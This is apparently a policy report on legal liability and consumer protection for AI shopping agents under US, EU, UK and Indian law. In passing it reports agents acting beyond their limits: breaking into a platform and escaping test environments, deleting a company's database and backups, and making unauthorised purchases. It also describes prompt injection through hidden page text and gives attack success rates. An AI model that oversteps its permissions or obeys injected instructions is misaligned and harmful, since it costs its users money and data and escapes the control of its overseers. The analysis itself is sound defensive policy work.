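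The second condition of the unfairness test is the difficult one, because a provider can argue that users could have avoided the loss by reading the approval screen. This argument is strong whenever the screen plainly showed the error. An approval screen can therefore catch some errors and shift the legal risk of the rest to the user, which gives providers a reason to add screens whether or not anyone reads them.

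The difficulty in Case C is instead showing any injury, since the guest got a refundable room under the limit at its listed price. The deception test fits better. If the app promised the best deal, its silence about the commission probably misled the user about something material. The answer is less clear if the app promised only "a suitable hotel" and its terms mentioned commissions.

### Whether penalties deter

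A company that cares only about money will take a precaution if it costs less than the penalty for a breach multiplied by the chance that an authority discovers the breach and imposes the penalty. A large enough penalty can therefore be sufficient even when that chance is small. A provider with a turnover of $200 million faces a UK fine of up to $20 million, so a $500,000 test is worth running if the chance of the full fine exceeds 2.5%. This is the best argument for relying on penalties, and it explains why legislators tie maximum fines to turnover.

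The calculation fails if nobody notices the breach, and in case C *p* may be close to zero unless an authority looks for it. The calculation also fails for small companies. UK law sets the maximum penalty at 10% of turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of $1 million would therefore face at most £300,000, far less than the $3.6 million that users lose in case D.

The weakness in the US is more basic, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021, the Supreme Court removed the agency's main route to refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. One remaining route is open only if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which rules out honest errors like those in cases A and D. Section 5 covers unintended harm, but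 the FTC can often do little about a first offence beyond ordering the company to stop. State consumer laws, some of which provide for penalties and private lawsuits, partly fill this gap.

Penalties also require evidence. At the Reuters event, Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that this creates a federal standard in practice, and that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced. That is a lot to infer from one remark, especially since Ferguson rejected detailed EU-style rules at the same event. Unless the law requires these logs, a provider that expects a lawsuit might equally decide to keep fewer records, because they would be the best evidence against it.

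Voluntary promises have some legal force. At the end of September 2026, the leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House, which an IAPP headline described as "morally binding". The FTC can hold companies to such commitments because breaking a public promise may deceive consumers. But this duty covers only what a company has promised, and it does not apply to competitors that made no commitments.

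Recent enforcement shows that authorities can act quickly after a well-publicised incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. By the end of September, news reports described a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Neither an investigation nor a complaint establishes that a company broke the law. Both also followed a break-in that made headlines, and a smaller harm, such as a $110 overcharge on a hotel room, would not attract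 that attention.

FTC chair Ferguson said in September that new powers might be worth considering once product-liability and consumer-protection law had proved insufficient, and that legislators should then not listen only to the established companies. Waiting for existing law to prove insufficient is reasonable if its failures are visible, but when commissions are hidden, the evidence of failure may never appear.

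### Federal limits on state rules

State law supplies much of the deterrence that Section 5 lacks, so it matters whether the federal government can override it. The presidential order of December 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but it cannot itself cancel a state statute. A state law stays in force until an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling displaces it.

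The order also asked the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs. That theory has little bearing on consumer agents, because a state rule that made an agent compare the price with the user's limit before paying would not require the model to say anything untrue. General state laws against deception are even less likely to be overridden, because they apply to every business and the order is aimed at laws written for AI. The practical risk is to a future state law setting baseline standards for agents. It would clearly be an AI law, so its supporters would have to expect a federal lawsuit.

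### What the EU proposal would require of agents

The European Commission has decided that existing law is not quite enough. Its review of EU consumer law for 2017 to 2023 found that the main directives were still necessary but had gaps online. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would therefore repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states, and add a chapter of specific digital duties.

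EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that breaching any duty in the new chapter would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to show that the breach distorted anyone's behaviour. The Commission could itself pursue certain widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In coordinated cases brought by national authorities, the maximum fine would remain at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

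The two articles on agents apply to an "automated system", which Legal 500 describes as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without needing human intervention. The definition does not depend on the AI Act. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the law firm Bristows thinks the definition could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. An agent is covered even if its user approves every purchase.

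Article 26 binds traders that offer such systems to consumers, whether the agent belongs to one shop or buys from many. When a consumer first uses the agent, the provider must make them choose whether to confirm every contract, only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or none. The provider must record the choice in a durable form that the consumer can keep, and the consumer may change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must show basic information, including the price and the trader's identity. Consumers keep all their rights when they use an agent, even on the most autonomous setting.

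If the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, regardless of the consumer's setting. An agent funded by commissions must therefore stop and ask each time a conflict arises, even where one funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions.

Applied to the New York booking, the settings would work roughly as follows.

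| Setting | A: $600 room | B: payment to a fraudster | C: hidden commission | D: "refundable" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | User sees the price and can refuse | Price looks right, and the hotel's name may too | User learns of the commission | Helps if the screen shows the cancellation terms |
| Confirm above $250 a night | Agent must ask, if it applies the limit correctly | No question, at $240 a night | User learns of the commission | No question if the room is under the limit |
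| Confirm nothing | No check | No check | User learns of the commission | No check |

Article 26 is a clear improvement in case C, although a user who learns of the commission still may not learn that an equivalent room was available for $190. In case A, a duty to offer a spending limit does little if the model sometimes fails to apply it, and it is again unclear what error rate is acceptable. Case B may fall outside the article because the fraudster changes where the money goes, not the contract with the hotel.

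Article 27 relaxes information duties when software acts on both sides of a contract. Article 26 does not cover financial services, so the three settings would not apply to an agent that takes out a loan for its user.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. If negotiations took two years, the rules would apply in late 2029 at the earliest, when agents may be much more widely used. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, however, calls 12 months short for businesses that would have to change their consumer websites across the EU.

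### How consumer groups, academics and lawyers responded

Consumer organisations broadly welcomed the proposal but said little about agents in their first statements. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a press release issued the day before the proposal was published, the European consumers' federation BEUC supports the act as a way to give people back control over their time and money. It mentions influencers, subscriptions and false "low stock" warnings. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, credits the Commission with years of serious work but argues that the proposal leaves too much for users to do.

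Article 26 is open to that criticism. It relies on people to choose a level of autonomy on first use, before they have experienced how often the agent errs, and to read what the agent shows them afterwards. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). More choice may be partly a burden for someone who wanted to delegate a chore. The alternative, requiring a safe result whatever settings the user chooses, would protect inattentive users better but leave providers less freedom in designing their products.

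In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the proposed measures together could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. Most of the measures don't concern agents, so the total is of little use for estimating the benefits of those that do.

Academic opinion is partly undecided. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) examined five aspects of the proposal on the day it appeared. They did not cover agents and left open whether the act would protect consumers well in that area. Busch is more enthusiastic. According to Dolejš, Busch calls the agent articles the most innovative part of the proposal and sees disclosure as the way to prevent agents from becoming "double agents". Busch is not a detached observer, since the Commission's impact assessment draws on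 Busch's research.

On the business side, law firms have examined the agent articles closely. Bristows is concerned about how broad the definition is. William Fry, the Irish firm that wrote the Legal 500 article, sees the rule on conflicts of interest as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, which would affect any company that funds its agent through affiliate fees or sponsored placements.

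### Pages that manipulate the agent

Both the old directive and the proposed act protect people from manipulation, but a person who delegates a booking to an AI agent may never see the page. BEUC cites a 2022 Commission study that found at least one dark pattern (a design that pushes users towards choices they would not otherwise make) on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Its blacklist includes creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice.

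Busch presumes that agents are immune to shaming and perhaps less sensitive than people to countdown clocks and nagging, but warns that research on whether language models share human biases is inconclusive. Agents are also vulnerable to tricks that no human would notice. Besides hidden instructions, Busch mentions tiny changes to an image that make the software misread it. In July 2026, before the Commission published its proposal, Busch listed the lack of any rule protecting agents from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which Busch's paper appeared, but they are not responsible for its content.

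Article 10, as worded, leaves the gap at least partly open. Suppose a real hotel's page offers a flexible room at $200 and a suite at $249, but falsely states, in text that only software reads, that the flexible room has sold out. The agent books the suite. If the agent tells the guest that nothing cheaper was available, the hotel has deceived a consumer through the agent, and existing law can probably deal with that. If the guest had set the agent to book without confirmation and hears only that the booking succeeded, it is harder to say who was deceived.

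An authority could still rely on the wording about distorting consumers' economic behaviour, since the guest did spend $49 a night more. However, the 2005 directive defines distorting behaviour as impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and a guest who has delegated the decision does not make one. A court might treat the agent's decision as the guest's own, which would be sensible, but the guest would be relying on a generous interpretation.

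The case is harder if the hidden text contains no false statement and only tells shopping agents to rank the hotel first. A human reader would ignore that instruction, but some models might follow it and others might not. Consumer law normally asks how a practice affects the average consumer, who is reasonably observant and careful, and there is no equivalent "average agent". A standard based on the most easily manipulated model on the market would make hotels liable for other companies' poor engineering, while one based on the best model would leave users of cheap agents unprotected.

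Legislators could avoid that comparison by prohibiting content that is aimed at software and contradicts what a human visitor sees, or that is meant to override the user's instructions. They could not ban all text that only machines read, because honest websites use it to supply prices to search engines and descriptions of pictures to blind visitors. Busch proposes more broadly that the law protect an agent's economic behaviour from distortion, as it now protects a consumer's.

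Either rule would restrain hotels and shops that trade under their own names and have turnover to lose, but it would do little about the fraudster in case B, who is already breaking the law and whom the authorities may never find. The guest's protection against that attack depends on how well the model provider and the agent provider have built their products.

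## When an agent counts as an unsafe or defective product

Three older bodies of law already govern how well a company must build its products. Product-safety law deals with *unsafe* products. If a toaster can electrocute people, an authority may order it off the market before anyone is hurt. Product-liability law deals with *defective* products and lets a person injured by the toaster sue the maker, usually without proving carelessness. Contract law deals with products that are merely *poor*. The buyer of a toaster that barely warms bread can demand a repair or a refund, even though the toaster isn't dangerous. An agent that books a $600 room when told to spend $250 looks more like the poor toaster than the dangerous one, and this determines much of its legal treatment.

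Legislators designed all three for physical goods. The EU's product-liability directive of 1985 covered movable goods, and a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. EU safety law still requires a batch or serial number on the product or its packaging, and defines a recall as getting the product back from the consumer. Traditional sales law compares the goods with the contract at delivery. A hosted agent has no packaging, never leaves its provider's servers and can change overnight, as in case D.

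Contract law has adapted furthest. A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires an agent to match its contract and be fit for its ordinary purposes, even if the consumer provides personal data instead of paying money. If it doesn't, the consumer can demand a fix and, failing that, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The reduction applies only to the price of the agent, so the guest in case A might get back a $20 monthly fee. Compensation for the $1,200 hotel stay depends on national law, because the directive leaves damages to the member states.

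### Whether EU safety law covers software

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, sets the EU's general safety test and has applied since December 2024. Companies may supply consumers only with safe products. A product is safe if, under normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risks compatible with that use. Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. "Risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity. Where the nature of the product requires it, the assessment must cover any ability the product has to learn and its protection against malicious outsiders. A product is not considered dangerous just because a safer one exists.

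The regulation defines a product as "any item" intended for consumers or likely to be used by them, without mentioning software. Lawyers generally took the omission to mean that software counted only as a component of a physical product, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*. In November 2024, weeks before the regulation took effect, the Commission published a Q&A that included all software in the definition. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024), an alert from another law firm, calls this position controversial. The Commission's position would require app developers to have a responsible person in the EU, label their products with the maker's details and report serious injuries.

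The European Commission has since gone further in its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), which expressly include apps and chatbots and extend the safety test to mental health, with depression, anxiety and poor sleep as examples. The guidelines also apply the regulation to the safety risks of low-risk AI products, which would include most shopping agents. But they are not binding, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the inclusion of pure software questionable given how legislators arrived at the text.

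The wording can be read as including or excluding stand-alone software. During the negotiations, some lawmakers considered extending the proposal to stand-alone software, which suggests that they did not think it was already covered. Project DISCO's *No, standalone software isn’t a “product”*, published at the time, argued that separate laws on cybersecurity and AI were a better place for such risks. The final text mentions software elsewhere, such as software "embedded into the product", so lawmakers could easily have added the word to the definition. But the text also refers to "non-embedded items" that change how a product works, and it is hard to see what those would be if no separate software counted. The regulation also excludes services, and the provider of a hosted agent could argue that it supplies a service.

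The dispute over whether the agent is a product hardly matters for the New York booking, because the test concerns health and safety, and overspending on a hotel threatens neither. It would matter for an agent that buys medicines, since a wrong purchase could harm someone's health.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A company counts as the manufacturer of an AI system if it develops the system or puts its own brand on someone else's. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, and it cannot use its terms of service to exclude that liability. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

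The new rules cover only products that companies first supply or bring into use in the EU after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still governs older products. An agent launched in November 2026 may therefore remain under the old rules until its provider modifies it substantially enough to make it a new product. Under the new directive's fallback definition, such a modification changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and makes it riskier. Giving a search assistant the ability to make payments might qualify.

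Each member state must also pass its own law, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Northern Ireland must implement the directive too. The rest of the UK keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity and leaves it uncertain whether stand-alone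 software is covered.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must judge this by what the public at large may expect, considering foreseeable use, connected products, the product's ability to learn and any relevant security requirements. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the text box saying "AI can make mistakes" is no defence. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for that behaviour. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that its updates introduce, as long as it can update the product. This removes the timing defence that the 1985 directive would have offered in case D.

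This test is difficult to apply to software that works most of the time. Suppose an agent orders the wrong medicine once in 50,000 orders. The same software handles every order, so a court cannot find the defect by comparing a faulty unit with a sound one, as it could with an exploding bottle. It might compare the agent's error rate with a careful pharmacist's, a rival agent's or zero, but the directive doesn't specify which. A mandatory check or a maximum error rate would help, because an agent that lacked the safety required by law would be defective by definition.

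### When the model provider is liable too

If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A component may be intangible, so a foundation model inside another company's agent appears to qualify. The directive covers software however a company supplies it, so a model provider's objection that it sells access to a service would be weak.

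The model provider has a better defence if the fault lies in how the agent provider designed its product. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and then asks it for a painkiller. The agent orders ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, and the user ends up in hospital. The model provider can blame the app's design if the app never passed the information about warfarin to the model, but the claim against the model provider is much stronger if the model received that information and failed to use it. Even then, the court would have to decide how much medical safety the public may expect from a model that thousands of companies use for unrelated purposes.

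The directive prevents companies from excluding liability towards the injured person, but it largely leaves the division of the cost between companies to national law and contracts. A large model provider might therefore require a small agent provider to bear the whole loss. The only special protection is for small software companies that supply components, which can agree with the manufacturer that it will not seek reimbursement from them. In the market for agents, however, the component maker is often the larger company.

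### Evidence and presumptions

A user cannot see why an agent ignored an instruction. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the case. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company rebuts them:

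- The product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
- A proven defect caused the harm if such defects typically lead to harm of that kind.
- The product is defective, or the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, for instance because of technical complexity.

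The user in the warfarin example could rely on the last of these without explaining how the model works. Sweden and Finland would make this easier still, because their drafts drop the word "excessive", according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. At a roundtable in Brussels in March 2026, business leaders and legal experts warned that differences between countries could lead to more litigation.

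Companies keep one potentially important defence. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A provider will struggle to use this defence when an agent overlooks part of an instruction, because developers have long known that language models do this. The defence might succeed for an entirely new kind of attack. Freeman and colleagues report that most of the countries they reviewed, including Germany and the Netherlands, keep the defence, while Finland's draft omits it.

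### Why the directive does not cover lost money

A person can claim only for the kinds of harm the directive covers. These are death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product, and the destruction or corruption of data. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. *Pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage, does not trigger liability by itself. If the painkiller puts the user in hospital for two weeks, the lost wages are recoverable because they result from an injury, but money spent on a wrong hotel room is not recoverable.

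| Case | Is there a safety defect? | Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: room over the limit and non-refundable | Doubtful, since the error endangers neither people nor property | $1,200 | No |
| B: payment to a fraudster | Arguable, since weak security can be a defect and the fraudster's part does not reduce liability | $480 | No |
| C: hidden commission | No, the agent works as its provider intended | $110 | No |
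| D: faulty update | Doubtful, although the provider is responsible for the update | $3.6 million in total | No |
| Agent orders a harmful painkiller | Probably, if it ignored a known risk | Hospital costs, lost wages and perhaps compensation for pain | Yes |
| Agent deletes private files | Probably | Cost of restoring them | Yes |

The exclusion matters most in case B. The guest could otherwise use the directive's rules on weak security, third-party attackers and evidence, but they don't help without a recoverable loss. In case C the exclusion changes little, because a hidden commission isn't a safety problem.

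ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion for companies that sell agents under their own brand. It also reports an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Payment law determines whether a bank must refund a wrongful payment.

Lawyers usually give two reasons for excluding pure economic loss. One careless act can cause financial loss to an unlimited number of people, and buyers and sellers can divide financial risks by contract. Neither reason is convincing for consumer agents. The losses in cases A to D fall on the provider's own users, whose number the provider knows, and those users accept the provider's terms without negotiating them.

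People can still seek compensation under other rules, including contract law and national negligence law, which varies widely. German law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses caused by negligence, whereas French law does not exclude such losses in principle. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made negligence easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would not have added new kinds of recoverable loss, so it would have done little for a German guest in case A.

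In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. That comparison does not illustrate the gap for shopping agents, because the Product Liability Directive already covers injuries and property damage from a defective AI system but not lost money. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about another difficulty, how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. The Directive partly resolves this for injuries by letting the victim choose whom to sue.

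### When an agent causes injury or deletes files

The painkiller example is a strong claim, but the company would have two arguments. The first is that the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar principle in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. This argument might help the company if its chatbot only recommended ibuprofen, but it is weaker if an agent placed the order, because that goes beyond giving information. The second argument is that the leaflet in the box warned against combining the two drugs, and a court may reduce the compensation if the user was at fault for ignoring it.

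The directive adds deleted files as a new category of harm. If a user asks an agent to clear old hotel confirmations from an online drive and it deletes ten years of family photographs, the provider must pay to restore them. If a free backup exists, there is no material loss. If no copy exists, the photographs' value is unclear, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The directive excludes files that the user needs for work, even if they also have a private use. This is stricter than the rule for physical property, which covers a laptop used for both work and leisure.

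Some of the most costly deletions therefore fall outside the directive. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted a company's entire database and all its backups. The company could not have claimed under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. In the UK, a consumer may have a claim under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 if digital content supplied under a contract damages their device or other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented the damage.

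### Design defects and chatbots in American courts

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and courts developed much of it. In a *design defect* case, some courts consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. For the agent that ordered ibuprofen, the alternative design would be an automatic check against the user's other medicines. In a *failure to warn* case, the plaintiff argues that the company left out reasonable warnings about a foreseeable risk, such as the agent's known tendency to overlook drug interactions.

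American courts long hesitated to treat software as a product, especially where the harm came from its content. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable for errors in a mushroom guide that led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms, because ideas and expression are not products. The court did suggest that software might be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

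A federal court in Florida relied on a similar distinction in May 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot the boy had used heavily. The court let her product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. It also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, an early sign that model providers may face such claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. In August 2025, the parents of another teenager brought design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI in California.

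In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a woman who had used their social media platforms as a child. According to Kumar and colleagues, her case concerned design features such as autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, and the companies reportedly planned to appeal. This focus on design would help people injured by a shopping agent, because design can prevent an agent from placing an order, and an order is harder for a company to describe as speech.

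These cases all concern physical or psychological harm. But most states apply the *economic loss rule*, which generally bars product-liability claims for purely financial losses and leaves them to contract law. The guest in case A would therefore face much the same obstacle in New York as in Paris.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets product standards and orders recalls, can also do little about unsafe agents. Its 1972 governing statute covers an "article" or component for personal or household use and focuses on the risk of death, injury or serious illness. The agency can regulate software that makes an oven overheat because the software is part of the oven. It probably cannot regulate an agent that exists only as software, and even if it could, a $1,200 hotel bill would not count as an injury.

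The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express promise or an unreasonably dangerous condition. A company that uses someone else's system would mainly be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. The bill as introduced counts financial injury as harm, so the victims in cases A, B and D might have a claim. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

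### India's rules on deficient services

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 avoids part of the argument over whether software is a product because it also covers services. A consumer can bring a product-liability claim against a manufacturer, a seller or a service provider. Deficiency in a service includes faults, imperfections and negligence that causes loss. Kumar and colleagues think this definition would cover a chatbot that gives customers false information about a refund policy, which is close to the mistake about "refundable" in case D.

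However, the Indian statute also excludes commercial and economic loss from product-liability claims. The guest would do better with an ordinary complaint about a deficient service, for which a consumer commission can award compensation for losses caused by negligence. The guest cannot file one if the service was free, which would exclude many agents funded by commissions, like the one in case C. Indian courts have not tested any of this. Kumar and colleagues find no consumer cases about AI so far, and they suggest that low public awareness and the authorities' limited technical capacity may explain this.

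### Whether strict liability makes standards unnecessary

Some economists and lawyers would respond to these gaps by extending strict liability, so that providers pay for every loss their agents cause but make their own engineering decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fills a million medicine orders a year and that ten of them injure someone, at an average cost of $50,000. A provider liable for all ten expects to pay $500,000 a year. An automatic check for drug interactions costs $200,000 and prevents eight of the injuries, saving $400,000, so the provider adds it. A pharmacist's review costs another $300,000 and prevents the remaining two, saving only $100,000, so the provider does without it. No regulator has to know these numbers, and the provider can revise its choice whenever a better model appears, whereas a detailed standard might keep requiring precautions that have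 become pointless.

The American economist Steven Shavell accepted this logic in 1984 but noted that it fails under some conditions, such as when victims do not sue or companies cannot pay. If only one injured user in four obtains compensation, the provider expects to pay $125,000 instead of $500,000. The interaction check would then save the provider only $100,000 but cost $200,000, so the provider leaves it out. The directive's presumptions should raise the share of victims who succeed in court, but they do not help a patient who blames the drug and never suspects the agent.

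Standards also make presumptions more useful to claimants, because someone who can show that the agent lacked a legally required check does not have to persuade a judge that a reasonable provider would have added one. Under the directive, compliance is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect, so courts could still expect more than a minimum standard requires.

Even if legislators extended strict liability to lost money, small losses would still not be worth suing over individually. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once, which would make the claims in case D worth bringing. But an organisation would first have to learn that 40,000 bookings went wrong for the same reason.

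The argument is weaker still if the provider would become insolvent. Suppose the company behind the medicine agent owns only $100,000. Without the check, the ten injuries would cost $500,000, but the company could pay only $100,000. With the check, the two remaining injuries would cost $100,000, so the company would save nothing by preventing the other eight. Victims can claim against the model provider if the model was defective, but not if the fault lay in the agent provider's design. The directive also permits member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

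Compulsory insurance would do more to restore the incentive, because an insurer could charge more to cover an agent without the check. The insurer would first have to define an adequate check and test each agent for it, which is much of the work of writing a standard.

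## A minimum level of security and reliability

An insurer or regulator testing agents has two things to measure. *Reliability* is how often an agent does its task correctly when nobody interferes, and *security* is how well it resists someone trying to make it fail. The $600 room in case A and the faulty update in case D are reliability failures, while the payment to a fraudster in case B is a security failure. Case C is neither, because nothing malfunctions.

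Reliability and security need separate tests because their failures arise in different ways. Mistakes in ordinary bookings happen more or less by chance, so a tester can count the errors in a random sample of requests and expect a similar rate next month. But an attacker who tries a hundred hostile pages and finds one that works will keep using it, so the average success rate across the hundred doesn't predict how often later attacks will succeed.

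An agent can also become more secure without becoming more reliable. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for Claude Opus 5. Without added safeguards, attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, down from 31.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8 did. A security test alone would not have revealed this kind of weakness, which causes case A.

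### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Databases once had a similar problem. Websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so an attacker could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, and has only learned from examples which parts of its input to follow. With more training, it follows the wrong part less often, but it can still do so.

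The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because a good agent follows ones like "Select the flexible rate to keep free cancellation." Anthropic points out that any page, advertisement or embedded document a browser agent encounters may carry hostile text, and that an attacker can exploit the agent's ability to click buttons, fill in forms and download files. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

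Outside researchers continue to find weaknesses in finished products. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study, conducted in January and February 2026, of seven browsers with built-in agents. Since 1995, browsers have generally prevented one website from reading another's data. In four of the seven browsers studied, a hostile page could bypass this protection by misdirecting the agent, which had access to both sites. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

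### Measured attack and error rates

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a benchmark of attacks collected by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs competitions in which people try to misdirect agents. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. The attacks aim at serious harm, such as stolen data, deleted files and unauthorised payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also includes a test of what an agent does wrong when nobody attacks it.

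| Model and test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, no added safeguards | 0.2% succeed on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 test environments not used in training, 10 attempts each | 3.7% of attempts succeed without safeguards, none with them |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each by an attacker that adapts | 0.54% of attempts succeed without safeguards, 0.25% with them |
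| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | 8.5% succeed within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, office and browser tasks | No attacker, but deliberately confusing instructions and permissions; a safe solution always exists | Unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of tests, or 4.3% when the model has a confirmation policy |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended reasoning switched on. Both companies have released newer models since.

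The two Gray Swan results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's set includes attacks from a later competition. Within 15 attempts, attacks on OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's. If the law had set a maximum of 25%, the model would have passed in Anthropic's test and failed in OpenAI's.

Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model. In the browser test, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. One safeguard is a program that inspects incoming text for planted instructions, and the other is a program that blocks dangerous actions. A small company that connects only the model to its own booking app might not get either. Regulators should therefore test the finished agent as well as the model, and the agent provider must be held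 responsible for the result.

OpenAI's test without an attacker is the closest of these to case A. It shows that a current model told to ask before buying still sometimes makes unauthorised transactions. The test's tasks are deliberately difficult, so the 4.3% should not be read as the share of ordinary purchases that go wrong.

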